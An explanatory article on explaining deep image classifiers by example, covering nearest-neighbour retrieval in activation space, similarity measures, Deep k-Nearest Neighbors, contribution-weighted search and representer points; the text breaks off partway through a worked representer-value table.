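# Explaining deep classifiers by example: training instances and concept vectors

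## What it means to explain a classifier by example

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "leopard" or "cherry" for a photograph, or "high risk" or "low risk" for a patient's record. A deep classifier uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, are learned from labelled data. There can be many millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network made a particular decision. One way around this is explanation by example, which shows people other inputs, usually from the training data, instead of the arithmetic. These may be inputs that the network represents much like the one it has just classified, that typify a class, or that illustrate a property to which the network responds.

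### From pixels to class scores

The image classifier in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper from the University of Toronto, is a good illustration because its layout is easy to follow, although newer networks had cut the error rate by a factor of three by 2015. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on about 1.2 million labelled images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web.

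A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Eight layers then transform these numbers in turn. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before. In the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the class scores, negative sums become zero. In the first five layers, each neuron takes in only a small patch, and the layer applies each set of weights across the whole image to measure the same local pattern everywhere. After training, the first layer responds to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. In the last three layers, each neuron takes in the whole output of the layer before. The first two of these have 4,096 neurons each, and the final one has 1,000, one per class.

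An input's activation vector at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. At the last hidden layer of the Toronto network, a photograph's activation vector has 4,096 entries. These entries are the photograph's coordinates in the layer's activation space, which has 4,096 dimensions. Each layer has its own activation space, so the same photograph corresponds to a different point at each layer.

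The final layer turns the activation vector into class scores. For each class, it multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Each product is the contribution of one feature to the score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. For example, a toy network has three neurons in its last hidden layer, two classes and no constants. An image has the activation vector (2, 0, 1). The weights for "cat" are (1.5, −1, 0.5) and those for "dog" are (0.5, 2, 1), so "cat" scores 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5 and "dog" scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.82.

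A direction in activation space is also a vector, and an input scores high on a direction when its activation vector projects strongly onto it. The image above scores (2 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2 on the direction (3, 0, 4), where 5 is the direction's length. An image with the vector (0, 3, 0) scores 0. A single neuron is a direction along one axis. The weights of a class also form a direction, so an image scores high for "cat" when its activation vector projects strongly onto the "cat" weights. Researchers also look for directions that represent properties that aren't among the network's classes, such as "striped".

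Photographs that are close in a classifier's activation space can be far apart in pixel space. For each of five test photographs, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" shows the six training photographs with the closest activation vectors at the last hidden layer. The retrieved photographs were generally not close to the test photographs pixel by pixel, and the dogs and elephants in them stood in a variety of poses.

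### Where the idea came from

Explaining a prediction by showing such neighbours is an idea that came from medicine and is older than deep networks. In a 2017 conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana described a neural network from the mid-1990s that predicted the probability of death for patients with pneumonia, and warned that such opaque models can be dangerous in health care however accurate they are. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (1999), Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues proposed a remedy that left the model unchanged. Their method uses the trained model to measure distance and finds the training cases closest to the one being explained.

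Keane and Kenny (2019) describe the procedure for the pneumonia network in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. It takes the hidden-layer activation vector of the new patient, computes the Euclidean (straight-line) distance to the vector of every training patient, and returns the nearest. They note that the 1999 paper reports no detailed results or user trials, so it contributed a method but no evidence that the method helps anyone. Around the same time, a group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also paired neural networks with retrieved cases, but it measured similarity on the input features, weighted by their importance to the network. Later papers mostly cite Caruana and colleagues and overlook the Korean work, which Keane and Kenny consider arguably more complete.

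The usual name, "explanation by example", comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He separates transparency, which means understanding the mechanism by which a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without altering it. Explanation by example is one of his post-hoc kinds, alongside verbal explanations and visualisations. He defines it as reporting, together with a prediction, the examples nearest to the input in the space of hidden-layer activations, and he credits Caruana and colleagues with the suggestion. He compares this to how doctors often cite case studies to support a treatment.

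A post-hoc method leaves the classifier unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy, but it also does not guarantee that the explanation matches the classifier's mechanism. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) argues that it may be easy to produce several conflicting and convincing explanations of one decision, none of them the actual reason. The paper instead builds the comparison with examples into the network. But a designer's intent does not make an explanation accurate, and the language-processing researchers Jacovi and Goldberg hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same checks as any other.

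### Starting from a query, a class or a direction

Lipton's definition covers one operation, which takes a query (the input whose classification needs explaining) and finds the stored inputs that the network represents similarly. These examples are most informative when the network has made a mistake. Keane and Kenny show a network that classified a handwritten "6" as "0". The image's nearest neighbours in the training data looked like sixes but were labelled "0", which traces the mistake to bad labels in that region of the activation space. Without the neighbours, the error would have looked like a simple failure to recognise a digit.

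A different operation starts from a class and returns representative instances, or prototypes. It is for someone who wants to know what a typical member of the class looks like, or which varieties the class contains, rather than why the classifier made a particular decision. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real data points, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) count prototypes as global explanations, about general behaviour, and similar examples as local ones, about a single decision. They also warn that most methods for choosing prototypes do not use the model, so the resulting prototypes give an overview of the dataset. Prototypes provide information about the classifier only if its activations were used to choose them.

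One can also start from a direction and collect the instances that score highest on it. The direction may be a single neuron or a vector computed from labelled examples of a concept. Either way, a person needs to see those instances to tell what it stands for. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses this method to check the names given to neurons. Its classifiers contain a layer in which each neuron should correspond to a nameable concept. For some of these neurons, the paper shows the five test images that activate each one most, for bird photographs, skin lesions and ImageNet, so that readers can judge whether the images fit the name. If the images for a neuron named "red beak" showed five birds on water, the name would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

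These operations can be used together. A direction can show which property a neighbour shares with the query, and prototypes can show whether the query is typical of its class.

### Heat maps and counterfactuals

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is probably the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the pixels of the query by their influence on the class score. One common version computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Lipton cautions that such a map is valid only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

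A heat map marks regions of the query image. It can mark the head of a dog without showing whether the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the texture mattered. An example shows a whole second image, and the person has to work out what it has in common with the query. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where a person may assume the colour matters while the model relies on the shape. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, had already reported that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, including that the user may not see why it is relevant.

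A counterfactual shows a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Poché and colleagues define it as the input closest to the query for which the model makes a different prediction. Some methods generate this input, and others pick it from the training data, as they would a similar example. A similar example only has to be close to the query, and it helps a person see which training instances resemble the query. A counterfactual must also lie on the other side of the decision boundary, the border in the input space where the predicted class changes, so it gives an idea of how near that border is.

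An influential instance is a training item that had a large effect on the trained model. An item's similarity to the query, measured by closeness in activation space, does not show that it is influential, because the network might have classified the query the same way if it had been trained without that item.

### Why a convincing example may say nothing about the model

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes how the model actually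 reached it.

People cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that better decisions by users prove anything about faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

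*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that when a heat map looks strange, the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A sensible-looking map is no more reliable, since a faulty method can produce one for a faulty model.

An explanation by example may not depend on the classifier at all. Suppose someone explains how a network classified a cat photograph by retrieving the training photographs with the most similar pixels. These would be the same for a good classifier, a bad one or one with random weights, so they give no information about any of them. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They ranked the training data by similarity to a query twice, once with a trained network and once with a randomly initialised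 one, and compared the rankings. Similarity computed on the raw input failed because it gives identical rankings, while Euclidean distance between activation vectors at the last hidden layer passed.

In about 62 per cent of cases on average, the nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance between raw inputs belonged to the class that the network had predicted. A user who saw a cat matched with another cat would have had no reason to object, but would have learned only about the dataset, not the classifier. A model-specific explanation comes from the internals of one model and is informative only about that model.

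An example must be model-specific to be faithful, but that is not enough. The network classifies an image by applying its weights, without looking up its training images. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore describes the nearest neighbours as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the one that made the prediction. The explanation "It is a cat because these are cats" is true of the surrogate, but it applies to the network only to the extent that the later weights treat images that are close in activation space similarly.

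That link can be weak. Suppose the toy network has a fourth neuron, with a weight of 1 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". It adds the same amount to both scores, so softmax gives the same probabilities as before. Two images that differ only in this neuron, with activations of 0 and 5, get the same classification but lie five units apart in activation space. A search for one image's neighbours may therefore return an image that the classifier treats quite differently instead of the other image.

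Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information in this way, because it approximates the model, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring that degree an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

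## Retrieving the training instances closest to an input

Finding a query's nearest neighbours takes the same steps for a modern image network as it did for the pneumonia network. Someone picks a layer, runs every input in the reference set (the stored inputs, usually the training set) through the network once, and saves each one's activation vector at that layer, along with its label. For each query, a program computes the activation vector at the same layer, compares it with every saved vector using a similarity measure, and sorts the stored inputs by similarity. The user sees the k most similar inputs with their labels, where k is usually small, such as three or ten.

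### Three measures that pick three different neighbours

Write q for the query's activation vector and x for a stored one, each with n entries. The common similarity measures are:

- Euclidean distance: d(q, x) = √((q₁ − x₁)² + … + (qₙ − xₙ)²), where smaller means more similar.
- Dot product: q · x = q₁x₁ + … + qₙxₙ, where larger means more similar.
- Cosine: cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²) is the length of x, and larger again means more similar.

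They can disagree completely. Take a layer with two neurons, a query at (2, 1) and three training points:

| Training point | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | **1.00** | 2.5 |
| B (2, 1.8) | **0.80** | 0.96 | 5.8 |
| C (1, 6) | 5.10 | 0.59 | **8.0** |

Euclidean distance measures how far apart two points are, and B is closest because it differs from the query in only one entry, by 0.8. Cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors, so A, which is exactly half the query and points the same way, gets the highest possible value. The dot product multiplies the cosine by both lengths, so it favours long vectors. It ranks C first because C is more than twice as long as B, even though it points 54 degrees away from the query. A second copy of the query would score only 5 and rank behind both B and C.

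The length of an activation vector reflects how strongly the neurons respond, so the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity depends partly on whether response strength should affect which training instances are closest. Cosine similarity treats a weak pattern and a strong one as the same if their proportions match.

The disagreement disappears if the program first scales every vector to length 1. The dot product then equals the cosine, and the squared Euclidean distance, ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 q · x, becomes 2 − 2 cos(q, x), so all three measures pick A. This scaling is common in current work. *Instruction Distillation* (2026), for example, applies it before retrieving the training images that look most like a query image.

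Cosine similarity is the usual choice for deep networks, mostly for practical reasons, such as that it is unaffected by differences in scale between layers. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a measure reflects how the classifier uses the activations.

### Early layers match colour, late layers match class

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of measure or k. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) tried every layer of one network in turn. Their method, EBE-DNN, trains a classifier as usual, freezes its weights and discards everything after the chosen layer. It then replaces the final classifier with a vote among the k nearest training images, ranked by cosine similarity. Each neighbour has a weight of 1/k, so if seven of ten neighbours are cats, "cat" scores 0.7 and becomes the prediction. The user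 sees the same neighbours that produced the prediction.

Dong and colleagues used ResNet18, a widely used network design in which they count 20 convolutional layers. They trained it separately on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The training sets have 60,000, 60,000 and 50,000 images respectively, and each test set has 10,000.

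One of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 queries is a blue car against a white background. In the first few layers, its neighbours are mostly blue-and-white images with smooth surfaces, whatever the object. Around layers 7 to 14, they are cars with a similar bonnet, headlights in similar places and visible tyres. By layers 18 to 20, some share little with the query except wheels and the general form of a vehicle. Six of the ten neighbours at layer 14 are blue, and Dong and colleagues infer from this that colour has a secondary role in the classification. This is a guess based on looking at the images, since they did not test whether changing the car's colour changed the prediction.

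Accuracy also varied with the layer, but it did not rise consistently with depth. On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the original network at all layers but one. On Fashion-MNIST, it was more accurate at only some layers, and the middle layers did best. On CIFAR-10, the vote matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but was much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. Dong and colleagues conclude that layer 15 generalises across classes, but the network's structure could also explain the result. A ResNet repeatedly adds the output of a group of layers to a copy of that group's input, so the output of a single convolutional layer can be just a correction to the network's running representation. A search based only on that correction misses the rest of the representation.

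These results mean that the choice of layer has to be tuned, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. The most accurate layer isn't necessarily the best for explanation. A late layer is closest to the decision, but its neighbours may look so unlike the query that a person learns only that they belong to the same class. A middle layer gives more recognisable matches, but more of the network's computation happens after it.

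### How many neighbours to use

For EBE-DNN, the number of neighbours, k, made little difference compared with the choice of layer. Dong and colleagues recommend ten neighbours for CIFAR-10 to balance accuracy against the number of images a person has to look at.

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) ran larger experiments in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, searching ImageNet's training images with DINOv2, a large encoder from Meta. An encoder is a network that outputs an activation vector instead of class scores, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. The nearest neighbour had the correct label for 81.1 per cent of test images. Labels were steadily less reliable for more distant neighbours, although even the hundredth neighbour's label was correct more often than chance.

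A vote among several neighbours raised accuracy to 83.2 per cent, but with equal votes it fell again as the number of neighbours, k, grew, because distant neighbours had too much influence. Geirhos and colleagues instead weighted each neighbour by 1/(2 + rank), which raised accuracy to 83.6 per cent and kept it stable for large k. A person looking at a row of neighbours should probably also give less weight to the later ones.

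The value of k that gives the best accuracy can be far too large for an explanation. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) tests 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 neighbours and reports the best result. Users won't study 100 photographs to understand one decision, but showing only five of them reveals only a small part of the vote.

A prediction is more likely to be right when all the neighbours agree, but agreement can't be relied on to catch mistakes, as Lee, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*. They tested this at NASA with a network meant to steer a drone along forest trails. The network classifies a photograph by whether the camera points left, right or straight along the trail. They replaced its last layer with a vote among three neighbours, which was right for 89.8 per cent of 5,184 test images, against 89.1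 per cent for the original network. The neighbours were unanimous for 4,287 of the 4,653 correct predictions, but also for 261 of the 531 errors. A unanimous vote was therefore right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a split vote.

The neighbours were more useful for finding a flaw in the experiment. Lee and colleagues had first split the photographs into training and test sets at random, and accuracy was close to perfect. When they looked at the nearest neighbours, they found that each test image had a near-duplicate in the training set, because the photographs were successive frames of a video. They then split the video into blocks, with a gap of 16 frames between training and test images. The accuracy figures above come from the corrected split.

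### When the nearest case is far away

A search always returns k neighbours, even if nothing in the reference set resembles the query. Poché and colleagues point out that where the training data is sparse, the retrieved cases may be so far from the query that their relevance is doubtful. A user can't tell this from the images alone or from their order.

Cosine similarity can be high even when the query is far from every training point. If the query in the earlier example moves from (2, 1) to (20, 10), its cosine with A is still exactly 1, although all three training points are now about 20 units away. Lee and colleagues show the distance beside each neighbour, which helps, but readers need something to compare it with, such as the distances between ordinary queries and their own neighbours. Geirhos and colleagues made such a comparison with DINOv2 and found that images from 64 classes outside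 ImageNet were further from their nearest ImageNet neighbours than ordinary test images were.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search several layers instead of choosing one, and check whether the neighbours support the same class across layers. They use the result to score how well the training data supports a prediction.

At each layer, the method finds the k training points with the highest cosine similarity to the input and collects their labels. For each class, it then counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is the class's nonconformity, and a low count means strong support. For example, if a network has three layers and k is 5, an input has 15 neighbours. If twelve are labelled "cat", two "dog" and one "fox", the nonconformity is 3 for "cat", 13 for "dog" and 14 for "fox".

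To judge whether 3 is a good result, the method uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled inputs that the network did not see in training. It computes the nonconformity of each one for its correct label. The p-value of a class is the fraction of calibration inputs whose nonconformity is at least as high as the query's:

p(class) = (number of calibration scores ≥ the query's score for that class) / (number of calibration scores)

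If 60 of 100 calibration inputs have a score of 3 or more, "cat" has a p-value of 0.60. If two have a score of 13 or more and one has a score of 14 or more, "dog" has a p-value of 0.02 and "fox" has a p-value of 0.01. The method predicts the class with the largest p-value, here "cat". The prediction's credibility is that p-value, 0.60, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, or 0.98.

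A prediction can have high confidence but low credibility when the input is unlike the training data. A letter shown to a network trained on digits might get a p-value of 0.05 for "8" and 0.01 for every other digit. The confidence is 0.99, because the training data gives almost no support to any other digit, but the credibility is only 0.05, because the data gives little support to "8" either.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, on house numbers from Google Street View (a dataset called SVHN) and on traffic signs, with k set to 75. It cost almost no accuracy. The original networks scored 99.2, 90.6 and 93.4 per cent, and the neighbour-based versions 99.1, 90.9 and 93.6 per cent. They then gave the digit and house-number networks inputs unlike anything in their training data and compared the average credibility with the average softmax probability of the predicted class:

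| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Credibility | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST digits | Digits turned by 45 degrees | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN house numbers | House numbers turned by 45 degrees | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower in every case, as one would want, but the two scales aren't directly comparable. On ordinary house numbers, the softmax probability was almost always above 0.8, while credibility was spread over the whole range, so a low credibility does not by itself show that an input is unfamiliar. Credibility also depends on the neighbours' labels and not on their distances, so a query far from all the training data would still get a high credibility if its nearest neighbours shared a label.

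Papernot and McDaniel used credibility to check the data. They looked for test images where the method predicted, with high credibility, a class that differed from the official label. They found a 4 labelled "9" and a 5 labelled "1", among others.

Papernot and McDaniel's best-known example is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet classifier had labelled "basketball". Earlier research had connected this mistake with the colour of his skin. Using the last hidden layer, Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images within the class "basketball". These images showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest training images showed white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white and with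 one hand raised.

They conclude that the ball contributed to the first prediction, and that this may add to the earlier explanation without contradicting it. The evidence for the ball comes mainly from the crop, which changed the prediction. The neighbours only provided candidate explanations, including skin colour, clothing, posture and background. Because the search covered only the predicted class, it couldn't have shown whether images from other classes were closer.

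Papernot and McDaniel also hoped that the method would resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that mislead a network. But in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin (2019) reduced the method's accuracy from 98.8 per cent to zero with an attack designed for it.

### The cost of search and the use of binary codes

An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, each stored as a vector of 768 numbers, this takes about a billion multiplications per query. Geirhos and colleagues do this as a single matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors. Searching early layers takes more computation because their vectors are longer, with tens of thousands of entries in the networks that Papernot and McDaniel used.

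Approximate search is faster. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns vectors to buckets so that similar vectors tend to share one. The program then compares the query only with the vectors in its own bucket, so it may miss a nearest neighbour in another bucket. Geirhos and colleagues use ScaNN, a program for approximate search, on a reference set on the scale of a billion images.

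Another way to save memory and time is to shorten the vectors. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (Stano, Benesova and Marták, 2020) presents a method for three-dimensional medical scans that reduces each activation to two bits. Networks for such scans can have hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The method first runs all the training scans of one class through the network and records how often each neuron takes each value. It then fits two bell curves (a Gaussian mixture model) to each neuron's histogram, because the histograms had at most two peaks. For a new scan, each curve contributes one bit, which is 1 if the neuron's activation lies within a set range around the curve's centre and 0 otherwise. Curves with low peaks always give 0. An activation near the first peak might become 10, and one far from both peaks would become 00. The method compares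 scans by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which their codes differ, which a computer can calculate very quickly. The program then searches an atlas of labelled scans of the same class and shows the k scans with the smallest distance to the new one.

Stano and colleagues tested whether the codes capture anything beyond the class by creating classes that contained known varieties. They took brain scans of 361 healthy people and added artificial textures, such as a chessboard pattern, to particular regions. Each of the two classes contained two varieties in the easier test and four in the harder one. They trained the network only on the class labels, and it predicted the classes with 99.3 per cent accuracy. They then scored retrieval by the weighted share of retrieved scans that belonged to the same variety as the query, with the first neighbour counting for half the total, the second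 for a quarter, and so on.

In the easier test, the scores were between 0.87 and 0.94, and the layer hardly mattered. In the harder one, the scores for the two classes rose from 0.48 and 0.42 at the second convolutional layer to 0.71 and 0.69 at the sixth. With four varieties, picking scans at random would score about 0.25, so the codes carry information about the varieties. Stano and colleagues say that deeper layers give better results, but this holds only for the harder test. No doctors took part in the study. It also did not compare the codes with a search on the full activation vectors, so it is unclear how much the compression loses.

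### Neighbours from large pretrained encoders

Recent systems often replace the trained classifier with a vote among the nearest labelled images, using a large pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 or CLIP to compare them with the input. Geirhos and colleagues call this a visual memory. Adding a class means adding its images to the store, and deleting an image removes its influence on the vote. Neither change requires retraining.

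However, the vote is less accurate than a trained classifier on the same encoder. In the ImageNet experiment, a single layer of class weights trained on DINOv2's output reached 86.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.6 per cent for the best vote. Results from EBE-DNN and the drone network suggested that replacing the last layer does not reduce accuracy, but those were small networks with ten classes or fewer. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found that, with encoders trained on images and text, the vote matched EfficientNetV2, a conventionally trained ImageNet classifier, but was less accurate than the strongest such classifiers.

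Geirhos and colleagues closed the gap by giving the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, and prompting it for the query's label. Accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent when Gemini was given only the query. But the answer is no longer determined by a simple count of the neighbours' labels, which was what made the explanation attractive.

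With a plain vote, the neighbours and their weights fully explain the label, but not why the encoder placed those images near the query. Encoders differ a great deal in which images they place there. In a small set of hand-picked examples from Geirhos and colleagues, when a photograph contains several objects, DINOv2's nearest neighbours mostly show one of them, while CLIP's tend to show a blend. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested encoders on finding the right item among near-identical ones. The top result was correct 93.1 per cent of the time with a DINOv2 model and 82.9 per cent with a CLIP model.

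In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues trained encoders on abstract shapes and textures generated by simple programs, with no photographs. A nearest-neighbour vote using the best of these encoders classified 37.9 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for an encoder trained on ImageNet and 1.8 per cent for one with random weights. In one error, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a weighing scale with a dial had similar-looking regions but belonged to the wrong class. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think the encoder had never learned that the metal body, the dial and its hand are parts of one object.

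A general-purpose encoder is a poor tool for explaining another classifier's decision, because the neighbours it retrieves are not specific to that classifier.

Even with the right network, it may be unclear which features make two images match. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) starts with two images that share a feature, such as two striped shirts, and looks for others that share it. Plain cosine search often returned shirts that looked similar overall but had no stripes. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) identifies the features on which the result depends. For a handwritten "4" that a nearest-neighbour classifier had recognised correctly, it found that 13 of the image's 784 pixels would have to change for the nearest neighbour to be a "9".

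## Making similarity reflect what the classifier uses

Two photographs can be close together in activation space because they share features that barely affect the classifier's decision. Euclidean distance ignores everything the network computes after the chosen layer, so it treats a difference of 1 in a feature that determines the class the same as a difference of 1 in a feature with zero weight. Cosine similarity and dot product also ignore those later computations.

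Researchers have tried to make similarity reflect what the classifier uses by including later parts of the computation in the comparison. Some use the weights of the predicted class, and others use the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. For one training image, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label, so it is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. These corrections change which neighbours a search returns, but several of them also bring the class label into the comparison, which makes the usual tests much easier to pass.

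### Weighting each activation by its contribution

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare contributions instead of activations. For the last hidden layer, their method multiplies each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, then runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour search on the products. They call the method COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations) and a network paired with such a search a twin-system.

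In the earlier example with two neurons, the query was at (2, 1) and B was its nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance. Suppose the network assigns the query and all three training points to one class, whose weights are (0.2, 3):

| Point | Activations | Contributions | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | (0.4, 3) | | |
| A | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 1.5) | 1.12 | **1.51** |
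| B | (2, 1.8) | (0.4, 5.4) | **0.80** | 2.40 |
| C | (1, 6) | (0.2, 18) | 5.10 | 15.00 |

A is now the nearest. B matches the query exactly on the first neuron, but that neuron hardly affects the score. On the second neuron, B's extra 0.8 adds 2.4 to the score.

If more layers follow the chosen one, there is no single weight to multiply each feature by, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with existing methods for making heat maps. The one that worked best, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the difference in the class score back through the layers, giving each feature a share. On a laptop, this one-time step took about 110 minutes for the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 features each. A new query took less than 30 seconds to weight and less than 0.05 seconds to search.

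Using contributions does not remove every irrelevant feature. The toy network's fourth neuron adds equally to "cat" and "dog", so it does not affect which of the two scores higher. Yet two cat images with activations of 0 and 5 on this neuron also have "cat" contributions of 0 and 5, which keeps them five units apart. Multiplying the activations by the difference between the two classes' weights would make this neuron's value zero for both images, but COLE uses only the predicted class's weights.

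### How much of the agreement is built in

Kenny and Keane measured agreement, the share of test inputs for which the nearest-neighbour search and the network gave the same class. They used a single neighbour for images. On MNIST, agreement was almost perfect with both raw activations and contributions. Across three set-ups on CIFAR-10, it was between 0.70 and 0.81 with raw activations and between 0.98 and 1.00 with contributions. Agreement with raw activations was lowest when the features came from a 572-layer network trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10.

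Part of this improvement arises because COLE computes the contributions of every image, whether query or training image, for the class that the network predicts for that image. It therefore multiplies the activations of images on opposite sides of a decision boundary by different weights before comparing them. In the toy network without the fourth neuron, an image with activations (1.1, 0.3, 0.2) scores 1.45 for "cat" and 1.35 for "dog", while an image with activations (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) scores 1.15 and 1.25. These activation vectors are only 0.2 apart. But the first image's contributions to "cat" are (1.65, −0.3, 0.1) and the second's contributions to "dog" are (0.45, 0.6, 0.2), which are 1.5 apart.

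Kenny and Keane had also removed every training case that the network misclassified, so the predicted class of every remaining case was its correct label. A search that skipped every training image with a different predicted class would therefore agree with the network every time, even if it ranked the rest at random. They report that agreement was lower when they kept the misclassified cases, but the order of the methods hardly changed. That check doesn't settle the matter, because only the search on contributions still had information about predicted classes, while the search on raw activations had none.

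Kenny and Keane's experiment on tabular data allows a cleaner comparison, though they did not design it for this purpose. They used small networks with one hidden layer on seven datasets. For the four datasets with two classes, the network had a single output neuron, so the program computed contributions for that neuron whichever class the network had predicted. On these four, mean agreement rose from 0.947 with unweighted features to 0.983 with DeepLIFT contributions. On the three datasets with more than two classes, where the output neuron did depend on the prediction, it rose from 0.863 to exactly 1. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights of a softmax layer separate the classes better. So contributions seem to help even when the weights do not depend on the predicted class, but probably by less than the CIFAR-10 figures imply.

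Agreement also doesn't measure whether the neighbours help anyone understand the decision, as Kenny and Keane point out. They give a few examples as evidence. In one, the network had recognised a handwritten "4", and they marked the most important shared feature, the gap at the top of the digit, in the query and its three neighbours. The nearest image from another class was a "9", in which a stroke closes that gap. A search on raw activations could have returned the same images, but it could not have shown which feature contributed most to the score.

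### Writing a class score as a sum over the training images

COLE divides a score among features. It is also possible to divide a score among the training images themselves, as Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) showed in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. The derivation is short, but it needs the final layer to have been trained with L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights. Training then minimises

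(1/n) Σ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of training images, Lᵢ is the loss on image i, W stands for the final layer's weights and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. When training has converged, small changes to W no longer change this total, so its gradient with respect to W is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂W + 2λW = 0, and therefore W = −(1/2λn) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂W

In other words, the weights are a sum with one term per training image. The weights of a class c affect the loss on image i only through the image's score for c, which is the dot product of those weights with the activation vector fᵢ. With softmax and the loss above, each image's term for class c works out as αᵢfᵢ, where

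αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / 2λn

Here pᵢ is the probability of c that the network gives to image i, and yᵢ is 1 if the image's label is c and 0 otherwise. To get the query's score for c, multiply the weights by the query's activation vector f:

score = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

Each term in this sum, called a representer value, is the dot product between a training image and the query, multiplied by a number αᵢ that depends only on the training image. αᵢ is positive for images labelled c, so similarity to them raises the score, and negative for all other images, so similarity to them lowers it. Yeh and colleagues call the two groups excitatory and inhibitory examples.

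The size of αᵢ depends on how badly the network does on the image. Suppose that 2λn is 1, and take three training images and their values for the class "cat":

| Training image | Probability of "cat" | α | Dot product with query | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
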